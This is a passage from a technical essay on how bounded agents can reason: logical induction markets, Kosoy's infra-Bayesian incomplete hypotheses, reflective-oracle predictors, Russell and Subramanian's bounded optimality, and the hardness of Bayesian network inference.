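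4. To value a trader's holdings, we consider every way of calling sentences true or false that obeys the rules for "and", "or" and "not" and agrees with the theorems published so far. These are the plausible worlds on that day.
5. A trader exploits the market if its net worth, across all days and all plausible worlds, never falls below some fixed amount but has no upper limit.

The prices form a *logical inductor* if no trader of this kind exploits them. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), a shorter presentation, says roughly that no polynomial-time strategy can earn unbounded profits with a finite tolerance for risk. This criterion is weaker than the Dutch book test. Someone who happens to know the trillionth prime can take 25 cents from the agent, but no fast method can keep taking its money forever.

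Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day 20, the trader has risked less than $10 by then. From that day on, every share it holds is worth $1 in all plausible worlds. Its profit then grows by 50 cents a day without limit, so the market fails the test.

A trader can also profit from sentences that nobody ever proves. Suppose it buys ten shares of one sentence at 20 cents and ten of another at 30 cents, for $5 in all. If a proof then appears that at least one of the two is true, the holdings are worth at least $10 in every plausible world, even if the axioms never settle which one is true.

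### Setting the prices

The agent sets each day's prices by working out how the traders would respond to them. This is circular, because the traders' orders depend on the prices, and the problem is especially severe for some sentences, such as χ, defined as "the price of χ today is below 50 cents". If the price is below 50 cents, χ is true and a trader should buy. Otherwise χ is false and a trader should sell. A trader that switches abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents will therefore trade at every price.

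The definition therefore requires orders to vary continuously with prices. A trader might order 0.5 − p shares of χ when the price is p dollars, where a negative number means selling. At 50 cents it orders nothing. Garrabrant and colleagues find such prices in general with a rule that adds the trader's order for each share to its price and keeps the result between $0 and $1. Brouwer's fixed point theorem guarantees that a continuous rule of this kind leaves at least one set of prices unchanged. At those prices, the trader buys only shares priced at $1 and sells only shares priced at $0, so it cannot profit in any world.

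The algorithm then has to deal with infinitely many traders:

1. It gives each trader a budget and scales down any order that could overspend it. If a trader has $5 left and its order could lose $10 in some plausible world, the algorithm halves the order.
2. It combines the orders into those of a single large trader, adding more traders as the days pass. The weights shrink fast enough to keep the total possible loss finite. If any one trader could exploit the market, the large trader would exploit it too.
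3. It searches for prices at which the large trader gains at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day n in any world. These gains add up to less than $1 over all time, so neither the large trader nor any of the individual ones exploits the market.

Garrabrant and colleagues regard this as a Solomonoff-style approach. Like Solomonoff induction, it combines every program of a certain kind, but its programs trade on sentences instead of assigning probabilities to whole sequences of observations.

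### Belief ahead of proof

A program might output 0, 1 or 2 on every input but take ever longer to run, with no single proof that covers all its inputs. For each n, the sentence "the output on input n is 0, 1 or 2" is quick to write down and can be proved by running the program until it finishes. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price of the nth sentence on day n approaches $1, however long the program takes. The same holds for any sequence of theorems that a fast program can list.

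The argument constructs a trader that would exploit the market if the price on day n fell below 95 cents infinitely often. The trader would buy one share on such a day, wait until the proof appeared, collect $1, and then repeat the process. It would gain at least 5 cents each time and never risk more than its initial dollar. Its profits would therefore grow without limit, so the price can fall below 95 cents only finitely often. A similar argument applies to any other threshold below $1.

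Logical inductors also learn relations between sentences. If exactly one of several sentences is true, their prices on day n add up to nearly $1 when n is large, even if nobody can yet tell which one is true. If a quick helper program gives an error message only when the slow program outputs 0, the price of "the output is 0" comes to be at least as high as the price of "the helper gives an error message". The agent can then use the quick program to predict the slow one without waiting for a proof of the connection or the slow program's result.

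### The last digit of the trillionth prime

Often an agent can find only a frequency, not a pattern that settles individual cases. One example is the sequence of sentences "the 10ⁿth prime ends in 7", for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on. Each sentence is short, but the known methods of finding the prime take a number of steps that grows exponentially with n. In the long run, a quarter of primes end in 7. If the same holds in this sequence, and no fast method can pick out a subsequence in which the share differs, even by using the market's prices, then the sequence is what Garrabrant and colleagues call pseudorandom with frequency 1/4. They prove that the price of the nth sentence of such a sequence on day n approaches 25 cents.

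This proof also relies on a possible trader. If the price kept falling below, say, 20 cents, a trader could buy on those days. The trader picks out this subsequence of days by looking at prices, so by assumption about a quarter of its shares would pay $1. It would gain at least 5 cents a share on average, and by limiting how much it has at stake at any time, it could exploit the market. If the price stayed too high, a trader could exploit the market by selling.

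An agent with these probabilities loses 2 bits on the digit, compared with about 3.3 bits for one that treats all ten digits as equally likely. It gains about 1.3 bits from its theory of numbers without computing the prime.

The result depends on the sequence we choose. If the sentence for day n were "the nth prime ends in 7", a trader would have time on day n to list the first n primes and check the last digit of the nth. The prices would then have to approach $1 for the true sentences and $0 for the false ones. The theorem on frequencies would not apply to this sequence, in which the trillionth prime would come up on day one trillion.

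A stronger version of the theorem covers the batches of sentences settled by digits of π. The share of true sentences in these batches never converges, because each new batch outweighs all the earlier ones. The stronger version therefore considers only ways of selecting sentences that place limited weight on sentences whose answers are still pending. If no fast method can predict the digits, the prices approach 50 cents, as they should, and the inductor avoids the simple mixture's mistake.

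### Statements that may never be settled

MacFie restricts the theory of such probabilities to questions that a computation can settle, because a bet on a sentence that the axioms neither prove nor refute has no defined outcome. Logical induction avoids this restriction by valuing shares in plausible worlds. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) explains that a market that paid out only on proofs would be predicting whether sentences are provable. With plausible worlds, even unprovable sentences can have positive probabilities, and the probabilities of a sentence and its negation still add to 1.

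Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price of an unsettled sentence cannot approach $0 or $1. If it fell towards $0, a trader could buy one share once the price was below 50 cents, another once it was below 25 cents, and so on. The trader would never spend more than $1 in total, but its holdings would grow without limit. Because nothing ever refutes the sentence, there would always be a plausible world in which every share was worth $1, so the trader would exploit the market.

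MacFie discusses an example from Kurt Gödel, who considered the statement that, for every n, at least one digit between the nth and the n²th digits of π is not zero. Gödel thought that its probability converges to 1 as one checks more values of n. The philosopher George Boolos asked how anyone would compute such a probability, and at what n it would pass 0.999. If the general statement is true but unprovable, a logical inductor becomes almost certain of the nth instance by day n, but its probability for the general statement stays below 1 even in the limit. Garrabrant and colleagues note that no computable method can both have probabilities that are consistent in the limit and become certain of every generalisation whose instances all hold.

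Boolos's question about 0.999 has no single answer, since different logical inductors can assign different probabilities to the same sentence. The mathematician Doron Zeilberger imagined a paper from around 2100 reporting that Goldbach's conjecture is true with probability larger than 0.99999. MacFie doubts that people would have to agree on such a number, partly because it depends on which family of questions they think the conjecture belongs to.

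### Guarantees without a date

All these theorems describe what happens eventually. Garrabrant and colleagues show that one could set every price to zero on the 23rd day and the market would still be a logical inductor, because a finite number of bad days doesn't affect whether it meets the criterion. The trillionth prime comes up on day 12 of its sequence, so the criterion doesn't constrain its price that day. Frequencies wouldn't have helped much by then either, since only one of the first twelve primes in the sequence ends in 7.

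A defender can reply that computer scientists rely on guarantees of this kind all the time. As MacFie observes, people who hear that an algorithm's running time grows in proportion to n log n usually expect it to work well in practice, although the definition allows an absurdly large constant. But this expectation rests on experience with ordinary algorithms. Garrabrant and colleagues themselves say that their algorithm has poor convergence bounds, and the trader that profits from unproved theorems gives some idea why. If the proof of the nth sentence appears only on day 2ⁿ, a trader that starts on day 1 and waits for each proof can buy on days 1, 2, 4, 16 and 65,536. Its next proof then arrives on day 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶. It needs many such rounds to punish a small error in the prices. (Garrabrant and colleagues chose this trader because it makes the proof easy, and a cleverer one would act faster.)

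The algorithm is also far too slow to use. It finds prices by trying possible lists of them and checking each one against every combination of truth values for the sentences involved. With 20 sentences and prices to the nearest cent, there are about 10⁴⁰ lists and about a million combinations. A machine that checked a trillion lists per second could need more than 10²⁰ years for a single day's prices, and later days require more sentences and greater precision.

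A better search could reduce the computation needed, but no logical inductor can run in polynomial time. Suppose one did. For each n, let χₙ be the sentence "the price of χₙ on day n is below 50 cents". A trader could run the same program to compute the price in advance, then buy a share if the price was below 50 cents and sell one otherwise. It would always be right and gain at least 50 cents per bet. By waiting for each bet to pay before placing the next, it would exploit the market at limited risk. This is Putnam's diagonal argument with a trader in place of a sequence. The continuity requirement doesn't prevent it, because the trader computes the price itself and can place a fixed order.

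One response is to weaken the traders. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that if traders had to write their orders within about n² steps, for example, the resulting inductors would be "dumber" but run faster. They would learn only the patterns that these weaker traders can find. Another part of the problem is that an agent that needs one probability for one decision must still compute prices for whatever sentences the traders bet on. Garrabrant and colleagues call their account "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". The 2024 paper describes the algorithm as a prediction market, but this doesn't reduce the computation needed to find the prices. Bounded inductive rationality, which came after logical induction, applies similar ideas to decisions.

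Slow proofs can also leave the price of a sentence wrong for a long time, even if some trader has noticed the error. A trader that has spent its budget on an underpriced sentence may have to wait for the proof before it can correct any other price. These delays don't matter in the limit, because a dollar that a trader will receive in a million days counts for as much as a dollar today.

Garrabrant and colleagues have a partial answer for cases in which feedback comes in time. If a fast program can work out whether earlier sentences in a series were true before the agent has to assign a probability to the next one, the average error of the agent's probabilities goes to zero. These conditions resemble level 1. Without such feedback, and if the share of true sentences never converges, the theorem on bias guarantees only that the average error keeps returning to near zero, and it may be large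 in between.

It is also unclear whether logical induction solves the problem of old evidence, which is how a new theory can get credit for explaining anomalies people already knew about. Garrabrant and colleagues say a good theory of bounded reasoning should handle this problem, but they do not claim that theirs does, and they call the case "interesting but unclear".

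## The view that a hypothesis need only describe part of the world

A hypothesis in a Bayesian mixture must assign a probability to every possible observation, including those the agent lacks the computing power to predict. The mathematician Vanessa Kosoy has developed an alternative in which a hypothesis may constrain some observations and leave the rest open. An agent can then use a regularity it is able to compute, without having to model everything else. One reason for this approach is that an agent inside the world it predicts cannot run a complete model of that world.

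### An agent inside the world it predicts

The strongest guarantees for Bayesian mixtures assume realizability, meaning that the true process is among the hypotheses the agent considers. *Embedded Agency* points out that an agent that is part of the world must rely on models that fit inside the world they describe. AIXI doesn't face this problem, but the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Embedded World-Models* objects that AIXI defines rationality only by making the agent much bigger than the environment it has to learn about.

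An exact description of the world can be short. A program can contain a complete copy of its own code, and the laws of physics plus a simple initial state might fit on a few pages. Running the description is harder for an agent inside the world. Suppose the agent spends T steps making a prediction by simulating the whole world up to the moment it announces the result. The simulated world contains the agent, so the simulation has to reproduce those T steps and everything else that happens in the meantime. If each simulated step takes at least one real step, the prediction takes more than T steps, a contradiction. The agent could leave itself out of the simulation when it predicts a distant star, but not when it predicts a share price that will move once it publishes its forecast.

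A mixture has the same difficulty. If it runs a thousand hypotheses for a million steps each, it takes at least a billion steps, so none of its hypotheses has time to reproduce what it does. Kosoy (2017), in *Forecasting using incomplete models*, notes that a forecaster always needs more computation than any of the hypotheses it considers, so realizability requires a world simpler than the observer. If two such forecasters share a world, realizability can't hold for both. If Alice's hypotheses include Bob's exact method, Alice computes more than Bob does, so Bob's hypotheses can't include Alice's method. The resulting "grain of truth" problem is to find a natural class of strategies that contains its own learner. In *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, Kosoy and Pathak (2026) regard it as still open.

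Wolpert, in *On the Computational Capabilities of Physical Systems*, proved a limit that does not depend on speed. No physical computer can correctly predict, ahead of time, the future of every system outside it. The proof assumes that the universe could contain a second computer as powerful as the first, and it resembles the liar paradox. With two computers, A and B, that answer only yes or no, it runs roughly as follows:

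1. We ask A whether B's answer will be yes, and we ask B whether A's answer will be no.
2. Suppose both are right and A answers yes. Then B answers yes, which means that A answers no.
3. Suppose both are right and A answers no. Then B answers no, which means that A answers yes.

Either way we get a contradiction, so at least one of the computers is wrong. Infinitely fast hardware would not prevent this, and neither would including the correct answer in a computer's input. The same reasoning applies to questions about the past, so it also rules out an infallible memory. But the theorem shows only that some question gets a wrong answer. A computer could still be right about nearly everything else, and the theorem leaves open which parts of the world an agent can predict.

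### Hypotheses as sets of distributions

Kosoy defines an incomplete hypothesis as a set of probability distributions over sequences of observations. The hypothesis is correct if the true process is any member of the set. An ordinary hypothesis is a set with a single member. The set must be convex, so if it contains two distributions, it also contains the distribution produced by tossing a coin, fair or biased, to choose between them. The agent assigns no probabilities to the members, and this kind of uncertainty is called Knightian uncertainty.

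One of Kosoy's examples is a sensor with three possible readings. With probability 0.3, the sensor gives one of the three at random, so each reading has a probability of at least 0.1 no matter what the sensor is measuring. The set of all distributions with this property is an incomplete hypothesis, and an agent can hold it without any theory of what the sensor measures.

Kosoy proved that for any countable list of incomplete hypotheses meeting some technical conditions, there is a forecaster that learns every correct hypothesis on the list. With probability 1, its forecasts converge to the set of distributions that the hypothesis allows, given the observations so far. The parts that a hypothesis leaves open can follow any process, even one that reacts to the forecasts. The proof adapts the traders of logical induction into gamblers that each bet on one partial rule. The proof does not cover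 how much computation the forecaster needs.

### Updating a set and choosing by its worst case

Kosoy and Alexander Appel extended this idea to decisions in a theory called infra-Bayesianism. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes the theory's rules for simple cases. The agent values each plan at its lowest expected reward under any distribution in the set, then picks the plan with the highest value.

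Updating such a set takes some care. Suppose an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others, which are blue or green in an unknown proportion. If a ball drawn from the urn is green, the agent gets $1. If it isn't, the agent learns this and gets $1 for guessing correctly whether the ball is red or blue. Before the draw, a plan to guess blue wins if the ball is blue or green, which has probability 2/3 whatever the proportion. A plan to guess red wins if the ball is red or green, and the probability of that may be as low as 1/3. The agent therefore plans to guess blue.

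The obvious way to update is to apply Bayes' rule to each distribution in the set. Once the agent learns that the ball is not green, the probability of blue ranges from 0 to 2/3 and the probability of red from 1/3 to 1. Red now has the better worst case, so the agent abandons its plan, although it had foreseen this situation.

Infra-Bayesianism prevents the reversal by keeping track of what the agent would have received in the cases it can now exclude. Each member of the set consists of a distribution μ, a scale λ and an offset b, and it gives a plan with reward f the value

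λ · E[f] + b,

where E[f] is the expected reward under μ. When the agent observes an event, it deletes from μ the outcomes in which the event doesn't happen, without scaling up the rest. It then adds to b the expected reward from the deleted outcomes. In the urn example, if blue has probability p, green has probability 2/3 − p, and this becomes the offset. Guessing blue is worth p + (2/3 − p) = 2/3. Guessing red is worth 1/3 + (2/3 − p) = 1 − p, which may be as low as 1/3. The agent keeps to its plan. (A final step rescales the whole set so that a certain reward of 0 has value 0 and a certain reward of 1 has value 1, which changes nothing here.)

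An agent can also give prior weights to several incomplete hypotheses and take the weighted average of their worst-case values. If an observation is impossible under every distribution in one hypothesis, all that remains of that hypothesis is its offsets, which no longer affect any choice. When each hypothesis contains only one distribution, the procedure reduces to Bayes' rule.

### Copied bits from an unaffordable source

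Suppose that every even-numbered bit in a stream copies the bit before it, and that the odd-numbered bits come from a computation too large for the agent to run. The incomplete hypothesis is the set of all distributions under which each even bit is certain to equal its predecessor, with any probabilities allowed for the odd bits. An agent that chooses by the worst case then gives each odd bit a probability of one half, because any other answer risks a loss of more than 1 bit. Over a stream of a million bits, its total loss is 500,000 bits, half that of an agent that always answers "one half". The agent can therefore use the copying rule even though it cannot use the full theory of the stream.

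An ordinary hypothesis that treats the odd bits as fair coin flips and the even bits as exact copies also loses 500,000 bits. If the odd bits are pseudorandom, no hypothesis the agent can compute does noticeably better, so in this case the agent gains nothing from using a set of distributions.

The outcome is different if the odd bits are partly predictable. Suppose a quick, rough calculation gets them right nine times in ten. A rival hypothesis uses this calculation and gives its results a probability of 0.9, but it wrongly models the even bits as unreliable copies and gives each repetition a probability of only 0.75. The table shows the average losses, in bits, of both hypotheses and of one that combines their best parts.

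| Hypothesis | Loss per odd bit | Loss per even bit | Loss over a million bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flips and exact copies | 1 | 0 | 500,000 |
| Rough calculation and unreliable copies | 0.469 | 0.415 | About 442,000 |
| Rough calculation and exact copies | 0.469 | 0 | About 234,500 |

Suppose a Bayesian mixture contains the coin-flip hypothesis and the rival but not the combination. The rival gains about 0.116 bits on each pair, so after 1,000 pairs it is about 116 bits ahead and has nearly all the weight. The mixture then gives each repetition a probability of about 0.75, even though the coin-flip hypothesis predicts every repetition with certainty. The coin-flip hypothesis lost its weight because it had only a placeholder prediction for the odd bits.

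We could add the combination to the mixture, but the number of combinations grows quickly. A stream with ten kinds of position and ten candidate rules for each has ten billion complete hypotheses but only a hundred partial rules.

Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, fills the unspecified bits with the predictor's own forecasts instead of coin flips. With two hypotheses, the effect is easy to calculate. Let w be the current weight of the copying rule, and let r be the rival's probability that the next odd bit is 1. The mixture's own probability p must then satisfy

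p = w·p + (1 − w)·r,

which gives p = r. The copying rule has no influence on the forecast for the odd bit. It also keeps its weight afterwards, because it predicted the bit exactly as well as the mixture did. If the two hypotheses start with equal weights, the mixture loses 0.469 bits per odd bit and at most 1 bit on all the even bits together. Its total is about 234,500 bits, the same as for the combination that nobody had to write down.

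When the agent only has to predict the next observation, rules like this one are what machine learning researchers call "sleeping experts", predictors that abstain on some rounds. Kosoy's sets are more general. For example, a hypothesis about a stream of numbers from 0 to 3 can require the next number to be odd without assigning separate probabilities to 1 and 3.

### What universal predictors learn about partial patterns

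The usual guarantee for Solomonoff's mixture M doesn't cover the even bits, which copy the odd bits, if the odd bits don't come from a computable process. In *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits*, Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011) proved that the mixture still learns to predict the even bits, and any other bits fixed by a computable pattern. But the proof requires calculating the probability that a 1 follows x by dividing M(x1) by M(x0) + M(x1) instead of by M(x). Without this change, the probability of the correct even bit doesn't converge to 1 for some sequences of odd bits, because too much of M(x) comes from programs that print x and then hang.

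Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, studied how fast this learning happens. An error here is the probability that the mixture gives to the wrong bit at a position the pattern fixes. They proved that the squared errors have a finite sum, but their bound on it grows exponentially with the length of the pattern's program. For some patterns, the errors themselves have an infinite sum, just as the numbers 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on have an infinite sum although their squares have a finite sum. For a rule that labels inputs within a fixed time limit, such as one that tells colour films from black-and-white ones, the bound on the sum of squared errors grows only polynomially with the length of the rule's program. The inputs can be arbitrary, so the predictor doesn't need a hypothesis that predicts the films themselves.

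Kusum's predictor has a stronger guarantee. Its total log loss on the bits that a pattern fixes is at most the length of the pattern's program plus a constant, because the losses on the other bits cancel out of the comparison. The guarantee extends to hypotheses that give only upper and lower limits for the probability of the next bit. If the true probabilities stay within those limits, the forecasts almost surely converge to that range.

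However, this guarantee requires a mixture that does nearly as well as every hypothesis computed from its own forecasts, and Putnam's diagonal argument shows that no computable predictor can do that. Kusum therefore assumes a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that reports whether a randomised program, which may itself consult the oracle, outputs 1 with more than a given probability. In borderline cases, where a fixed answer could create a contradiction, the oracle may answer at random. With such an oracle, the predictor belongs to its own class of hypotheses, so realizability can hold even in a world that contains the predictor. Some reflective oracles are limit-computable, but that does not mean an agent with a limited computing budget can compute them.

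### Two rules that the agent cannot combine

A bounded agent may be able to learn each of two incomplete hypotheses but not their conjunction. In an example from Kosoy, Alice answers yes-or-no questions from Bob and Carol. After each answer, the person who asked reveals whether it was correct. One hypothesis is that a question always has the same answer, whoever asks it. Alice can use this by remembering the answers she has heard. Another hypothesis is a program that simulates Carol in real time, so Alice can answer each of Carol's questions as it comes.

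Suppose that Bob asks a question today that Carol will first ask in a thousand years. Together, the two hypotheses determine the answer, but to find it Alice would have to simulate Carol a thousand years ahead. If Carol is never going to ask the question, the search might never end. Alice can learn both rules, in the sense that she repeats known answers correctly and gets all of Carol's questions right, but she can't use everything the rules jointly imply. For her, the supposedly harmless step from knowing P and knowing Q to knowing "P and Q" is the one that takes a lot of computation.

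Alice has enough compute to evaluate a weaker conjunction. She might assume only that Bob's question has the same answer as any identical question that Carol asks within the next thousand steps, and simulate Carol for that long. But her hypothesis then contains a time limit that has nothing to do with Bob or Carol, when the claim she would like to consider is that Carol's answers are always right.

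### Conservation laws as partial constraints

A conservation law can serve as an incomplete hypothesis when the theory behind it takes too much computation to simulate. Suppose 100 litres of water slosh between two connected tanks, sealed off from everything else. The theory of fluids determines how much water each tank holds at any moment, but simulating the turbulence requires far more computation than the agent can do. The theory also implies that the total never changes, so if the left tank holds 63 litres, the agent needs only one subtraction to work out that the right one holds 37.

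Suppose each tank has a gauge that shows whole litres. An agent that treats all 101 possible readings as equally likely loses about 6.7 bits on each gauge. An agent that knows the law still loses about 6.7 bits on whichever gauge it reads first, but nothing on the other. The two readings correspond to the odd and even bits in the earlier example.

The full theory, with the starting conditions filled in, is a single distribution over readings. The law corresponds to the set of all distributions under which the two readings add up to 100. This set contains the full theory's distribution and those of many rival theories that assume a different viscosity or tank shape. An agent that is wrong about such details can still rely on the law. The law is also as accurate for next year as for the next second, whereas the errors of an approximate simulation of turbulence grow with time.

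Kosoy and Pathak study hypotheses with this mathematical form. The agent repeatedly chooses an action x and sees an outcome y, both of which are lists of numbers. A hypothesis requires the expected outcome to satisfy linear equations, written

Cy + Bx + d = 0.

For the tanks, the equation is y₁ + y₂ − 100 = 0. Since it concerns expected values, it also allows for gauges with random errors that average to zero.

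The law can also guide decisions. Suppose the agent can sell either all the water in the left tank or half the water in each tank, at $1 per litre. The left tank might be empty, so selling its contents has a worst-case value of $0. Selling half the water in each tank brings in $50 however the water moves.

### The costs of caution and of learning

Choosing by the worst case can waste opportunities. If the left tank in fact always holds 80 litres, the agent that sells half of each tank earns $50 when it could have had $80. The theory doesn't count this as a failure. In Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, and in the later work with Pathak, the regret over T rounds is

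T · V* − the expected total reward,

where V* is the best worst-case value under the true hypothesis. Here V* is $50, so the agent has no regret. Kosoy and Pathak acknowledge that this is an easier target than the best choice in hindsight. A defender can reply that the agent needs a more specific hypothesis. If its list includes the correct hypothesis that the left tank always holds at least 80 litres, the worst-case value to aim for rises to $80. This helps only if someone has put that hypothesis on the list and the agent can afford to learn it.

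The agent is also cautious only about what a hypothesis leaves open. When it is unsure which hypothesis is correct, it can be optimistic, as in a simple learning method that Kosoy and Pathak describe:

1. The learner keeps a set of average outcomes that it thinks possible for each action. These sets start small. If an action has no possible outcomes yet, the learner tries that action.
2. Otherwise it picks the action with the best worst case among the outcomes in its sets. Since the sets may leave out some bad outcomes, its estimates tend to be too high.
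3. It repeats the action for n rounds and averages the outcomes.
4. If the average lies within the set, the reward was at least as good as the learner expected, so it changes nothing. If the average lies outside, the learner enlarges its sets to include it.

The learner can incur a large loss only in rounds that lead to an enlargement, and the number of enlargements grows no faster than log n. If some outcomes that the true hypothesis allows never occur, the learner never has to find out about them.

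Experimental evidence for worst-case choice is limited so far. Aryal and colleagues built what they describe as the first working infra-Bayesian learning agent, for problems with few outcomes and no lasting state. In an environment with Knightian uncertainty, it had lower worst-case regret than ordinary learning agents. This comparison favours the infra-Bayesian agent because it is designed to optimise the worst case.

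They also tested the infra-Bayesian agent on Newcomb's problem, in which the world contains a predictor of the agent's choice. The agent may take a closed box alone or together with an open box that holds $1,000. The closed box holds $1 million only if the predictor expected the agent to leave the open one. The infra-Bayesian agent took only the closed box, which was the best strategy, and did better than the agents based on classical decision theories.

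Learning an incomplete hypothesis can also take too much computation. In repeated choices with linear constraints, the lowest regret that any learner can guarantee over T rounds grows in proportion to √T, so a hundredfold increase in rounds cuts the average regret per round tenfold. Kosoy's 2024 method achieved this rate but had no guarantee on computing time. Kosoy and Pathak found a special case in which a learner matches the rate, up to logarithmic factors, in polynomial time. This case requires that the actions and outcomes lie within balls, that the reward is linear, and that the constraints are not nearly tangent to the ball of outcomes.

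They also show that several small generalisations of this case are NP-hard, so a fast method for any of them could be used to solve a huge range of search problems that nobody yet knows how to solve quickly. An agent may therefore be unable to learn a partial rule that it could easily apply once told it.

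## The view that the whole program should be judged, not its hypotheses

The views so far concern which hypotheses an agent should hold and how much weight each should get. Other researchers judge the agent's program as a whole. For them, the right program is the one that gets the best results in the time available on the machine that has to run it. That program may contain a correct hypothesis, a crude rule of thumb or no hypothesis at all.

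### Bounded optimality

Russell and Subramanian (1995) made this idea precise in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*. They first describe an agent's behavior by a function f that maps everything it has perceived so far to its next action. Waiting counts as an action, so f specifies when the agent acts as well as what it does. A program l running on a machine M produces one such function, and Feasible(M) is the set of all functions that some program can produce on M. This set is much smaller than the set of computable functions, because the program must give each output at the right moment, while computability only requires that some program eventually give the right output.

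Let V be the agent's expected score over a set of possible environments **E**, each with its own probability. Then

- a perfectly rational agent has the function f with the highest V(f, **E**) among all functions;
- a bounded-optimal agent has the program l with the highest V(l, M, **E**) among all programs that run on M.

A chess program that searches every line of play to the end would find the best move in any position, but it might take 10⁵⁰ times too long. Russell and Subramanian call such a program calculatively rational, since it eventually returns what would have been the right choice when it started, but it would lose every tournament game on time. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold 2 to the power of 2²⁶ different programs. Only a tiny share of these play legal chess, but at least one has the best expected tournament result, and any program that does is bounded-optimal.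 Unlike perfect rationality, bounded optimality is by definition achieved by some program on the machine.

An earlier proposal was to choose each computation well. I. J. Good called this "type II" rationality in 1971 and defined it as maximising expected utility while taking into account the time and other resources that deliberation uses. In chess with a time limit for each move, a type II player examines the positions that lead it to the best move it could find within the limit. But working out which positions to examine also takes time, and it is often harder than choosing a move. Bounded optimality avoids this problem because everything the program computes counts against its time, including decisions about what to compute next. AIXI-tl, by comparison, matches the best program within its limits but takes about 2ˡ times as long as that program is allowed.

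### Sorting letters against a deadline

Russell and Subramanian derive bounded-optimal programs for a simple kind of machine, using an automatic mail sorter as the example. The sorter reads the postcode on a letter and must send the letter to a bin before the next one arrives. It has several recognition routines, each with a running time and a quality, which is the expected reward from acting on its output. The program is a list of routines to run in order. When time runs out, the sorter acts on the output of the highest-quality routine that has finished.

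If the deadline is known, the best program is the single routine of highest quality that finishes in time. If there is no deadline but each second costs c, the best program is the routine for which quality minus c times running time is highest. Uncertain deadlines are more interesting. Take three routines:

- a quick one that needs 2 seconds and has quality 0.2;
- a medium one that needs 5 seconds and has quality 0.5;
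- a slow one that needs 7 seconds and has quality 0.7.

If the deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in the next 10 seconds, the slow routine has a 0.3 probability of finishing in time, so running it alone is worth 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Running the medium routine alone is worth 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, although its advice is worse. A perfect routine that needed 11 seconds would be worth nothing.

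Running the quick routine first and then the medium one is also worth 0.25, because the gain from an early answer offsets the delay to the better one. If the quick routine had quality 0.3, the pair would be worth 0.30 and beat any routine run alone. In a simulation with 40 neural networks of different speeds, the best sequence did about 7 per cent better than the best single network when letters arrived every 10 seconds on average, with no extra hardware. It also continued to perform well when the arrival times became more irregular.

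### A program that suits any deadline

The best program can change with every small change in the machine or the deadline. Russell and Subramanian therefore define a looser standard, asymptotic bounded optimality. Let V*(l, M, n) be the worst score of program l on machine M in any environment of complexity n. The program meets the standard if there are fixed numbers k and n₀ such that

V*(l, kM, n) ≥ V*(l′, M, n)

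for every rival program l′ and every n above n₀, where kM is the same machine made k times faster. In other words, the program would need only a faster machine to do at least as well as any rival in hard enough environments. This resembles the usual practice in complexity theory of ignoring constant factors in running time.

With this standard, one program can serve for a whole range of deadlines:

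1. Find the best program for a deadline of 1 second, then for 2 seconds, 4 seconds, 8 seconds and so on.
2. Run these programs one after another.
3. When the deadline arrives, use the best answer so far.

With the three routines above, the program for the first deadline does nothing, the programs for the second and third run the quick routine, and the program for the fourth runs the slow routine. On a machine four times faster, the quick routine's answer is ready after half a second and the slow routine's after 2.75 seconds. On the original machine, the optimal sequence gives its first answer after 2 seconds and the medium routine's answer after 7, so the universal program is never behind.

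The factor of four comes from running the programs with a series of doubling deadlines. For any deadline of t seconds, where t is at least 1, the first deadline in the series that is no shorter than t is less than 2t. Running every program up to and including the one for that deadline takes less than twice as long as the deadline, so less than 4t in total. A machine four times faster finishes them all within t seconds. The factor is larger if the individual programs are optimal only up to a constant. The universal program also needs a signal that the deadline has arrived. If an answer instead loses value at a steady rate as time passes, somebody has to specify how good it must be before the program stops.

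### How hard Bayesian inference is

Results about Bayesian networks give reasons to doubt that the best program is always a Bayesian one that takes a few shortcuts. If it were, judging programs rather than hypotheses would make little practical difference. A Bayesian network consists of variables, arrows between them, and a table for each variable that gives its probabilities for every combination of values of the variables that point to it. The probability that all the variables take a particular set of values is the product of the matching entries, one from each table. Inference means computing the probabilities of some variables' values given the observed values of others.

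In 1990 Gregory Cooper proved that exact inference in Bayesian networks is NP-hard. Huggins (2013) explains in *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks* that this is essentially because a network can encode a logical puzzle. To encode the formula "(A or not B) and (B or C)", we can make A, B and C fair coin flips, add a variable for each bracket that is true exactly when the bracket is, and add a last variable that is true when both brackets are. Four of the eight combinations satisfy the formula, so the last variable is true with probability 1/2. For a formula with n letters, this probability is the number of solutions divided by 2ⁿ. Anyone who could compute it quickly could also tell quickly whether the formula has a solution, and nobody knows how to do that quickly for every formula.

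An approximate answer might seem a reasonable compromise, but Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that approximation is NP-hard too. They considered two kinds of guarantee. If p is the true probability and V the estimate, a relative approximation satisfies

p/(1 + ε) ≤ V ≤ p(1 + ε),

and an absolute approximation satisfies

p − ε ≤ V ≤ p + ε.

A relative approximation must be zero when p is zero and positive otherwise, so it still reveals whether the formula has a solution.

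An absolute approximation can also solve the puzzle if it can take evidence into account. Suppose a method's estimates are always within 0.49 of the right answer, and we ask how probable A is, given that the formula is true. If the estimate is above one half, the true probability is above zero, so some solution has A true. Otherwise the true probability is below 1, so some solution has A false. We fix A to match and ask the same question about B, then C, until every letter has a value. If the formula has a solution, this procedure finds one. Random sampling does not avoid the difficulty. Dagum and Luby showed that a fast randomised method with either guarantee would give fast randomised methods for all the search problems in the class NP. Complexity theorists do not expect such methods to exist. Dagum and Chavez (1993), in *Approximating Probabilistic Inference in Bayesian Belief Networks*,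 point out that a simple sampling method needs a finite number of samples only if the probability being estimated is above zero, and that even deciding whether it is above zero is NP-hard.

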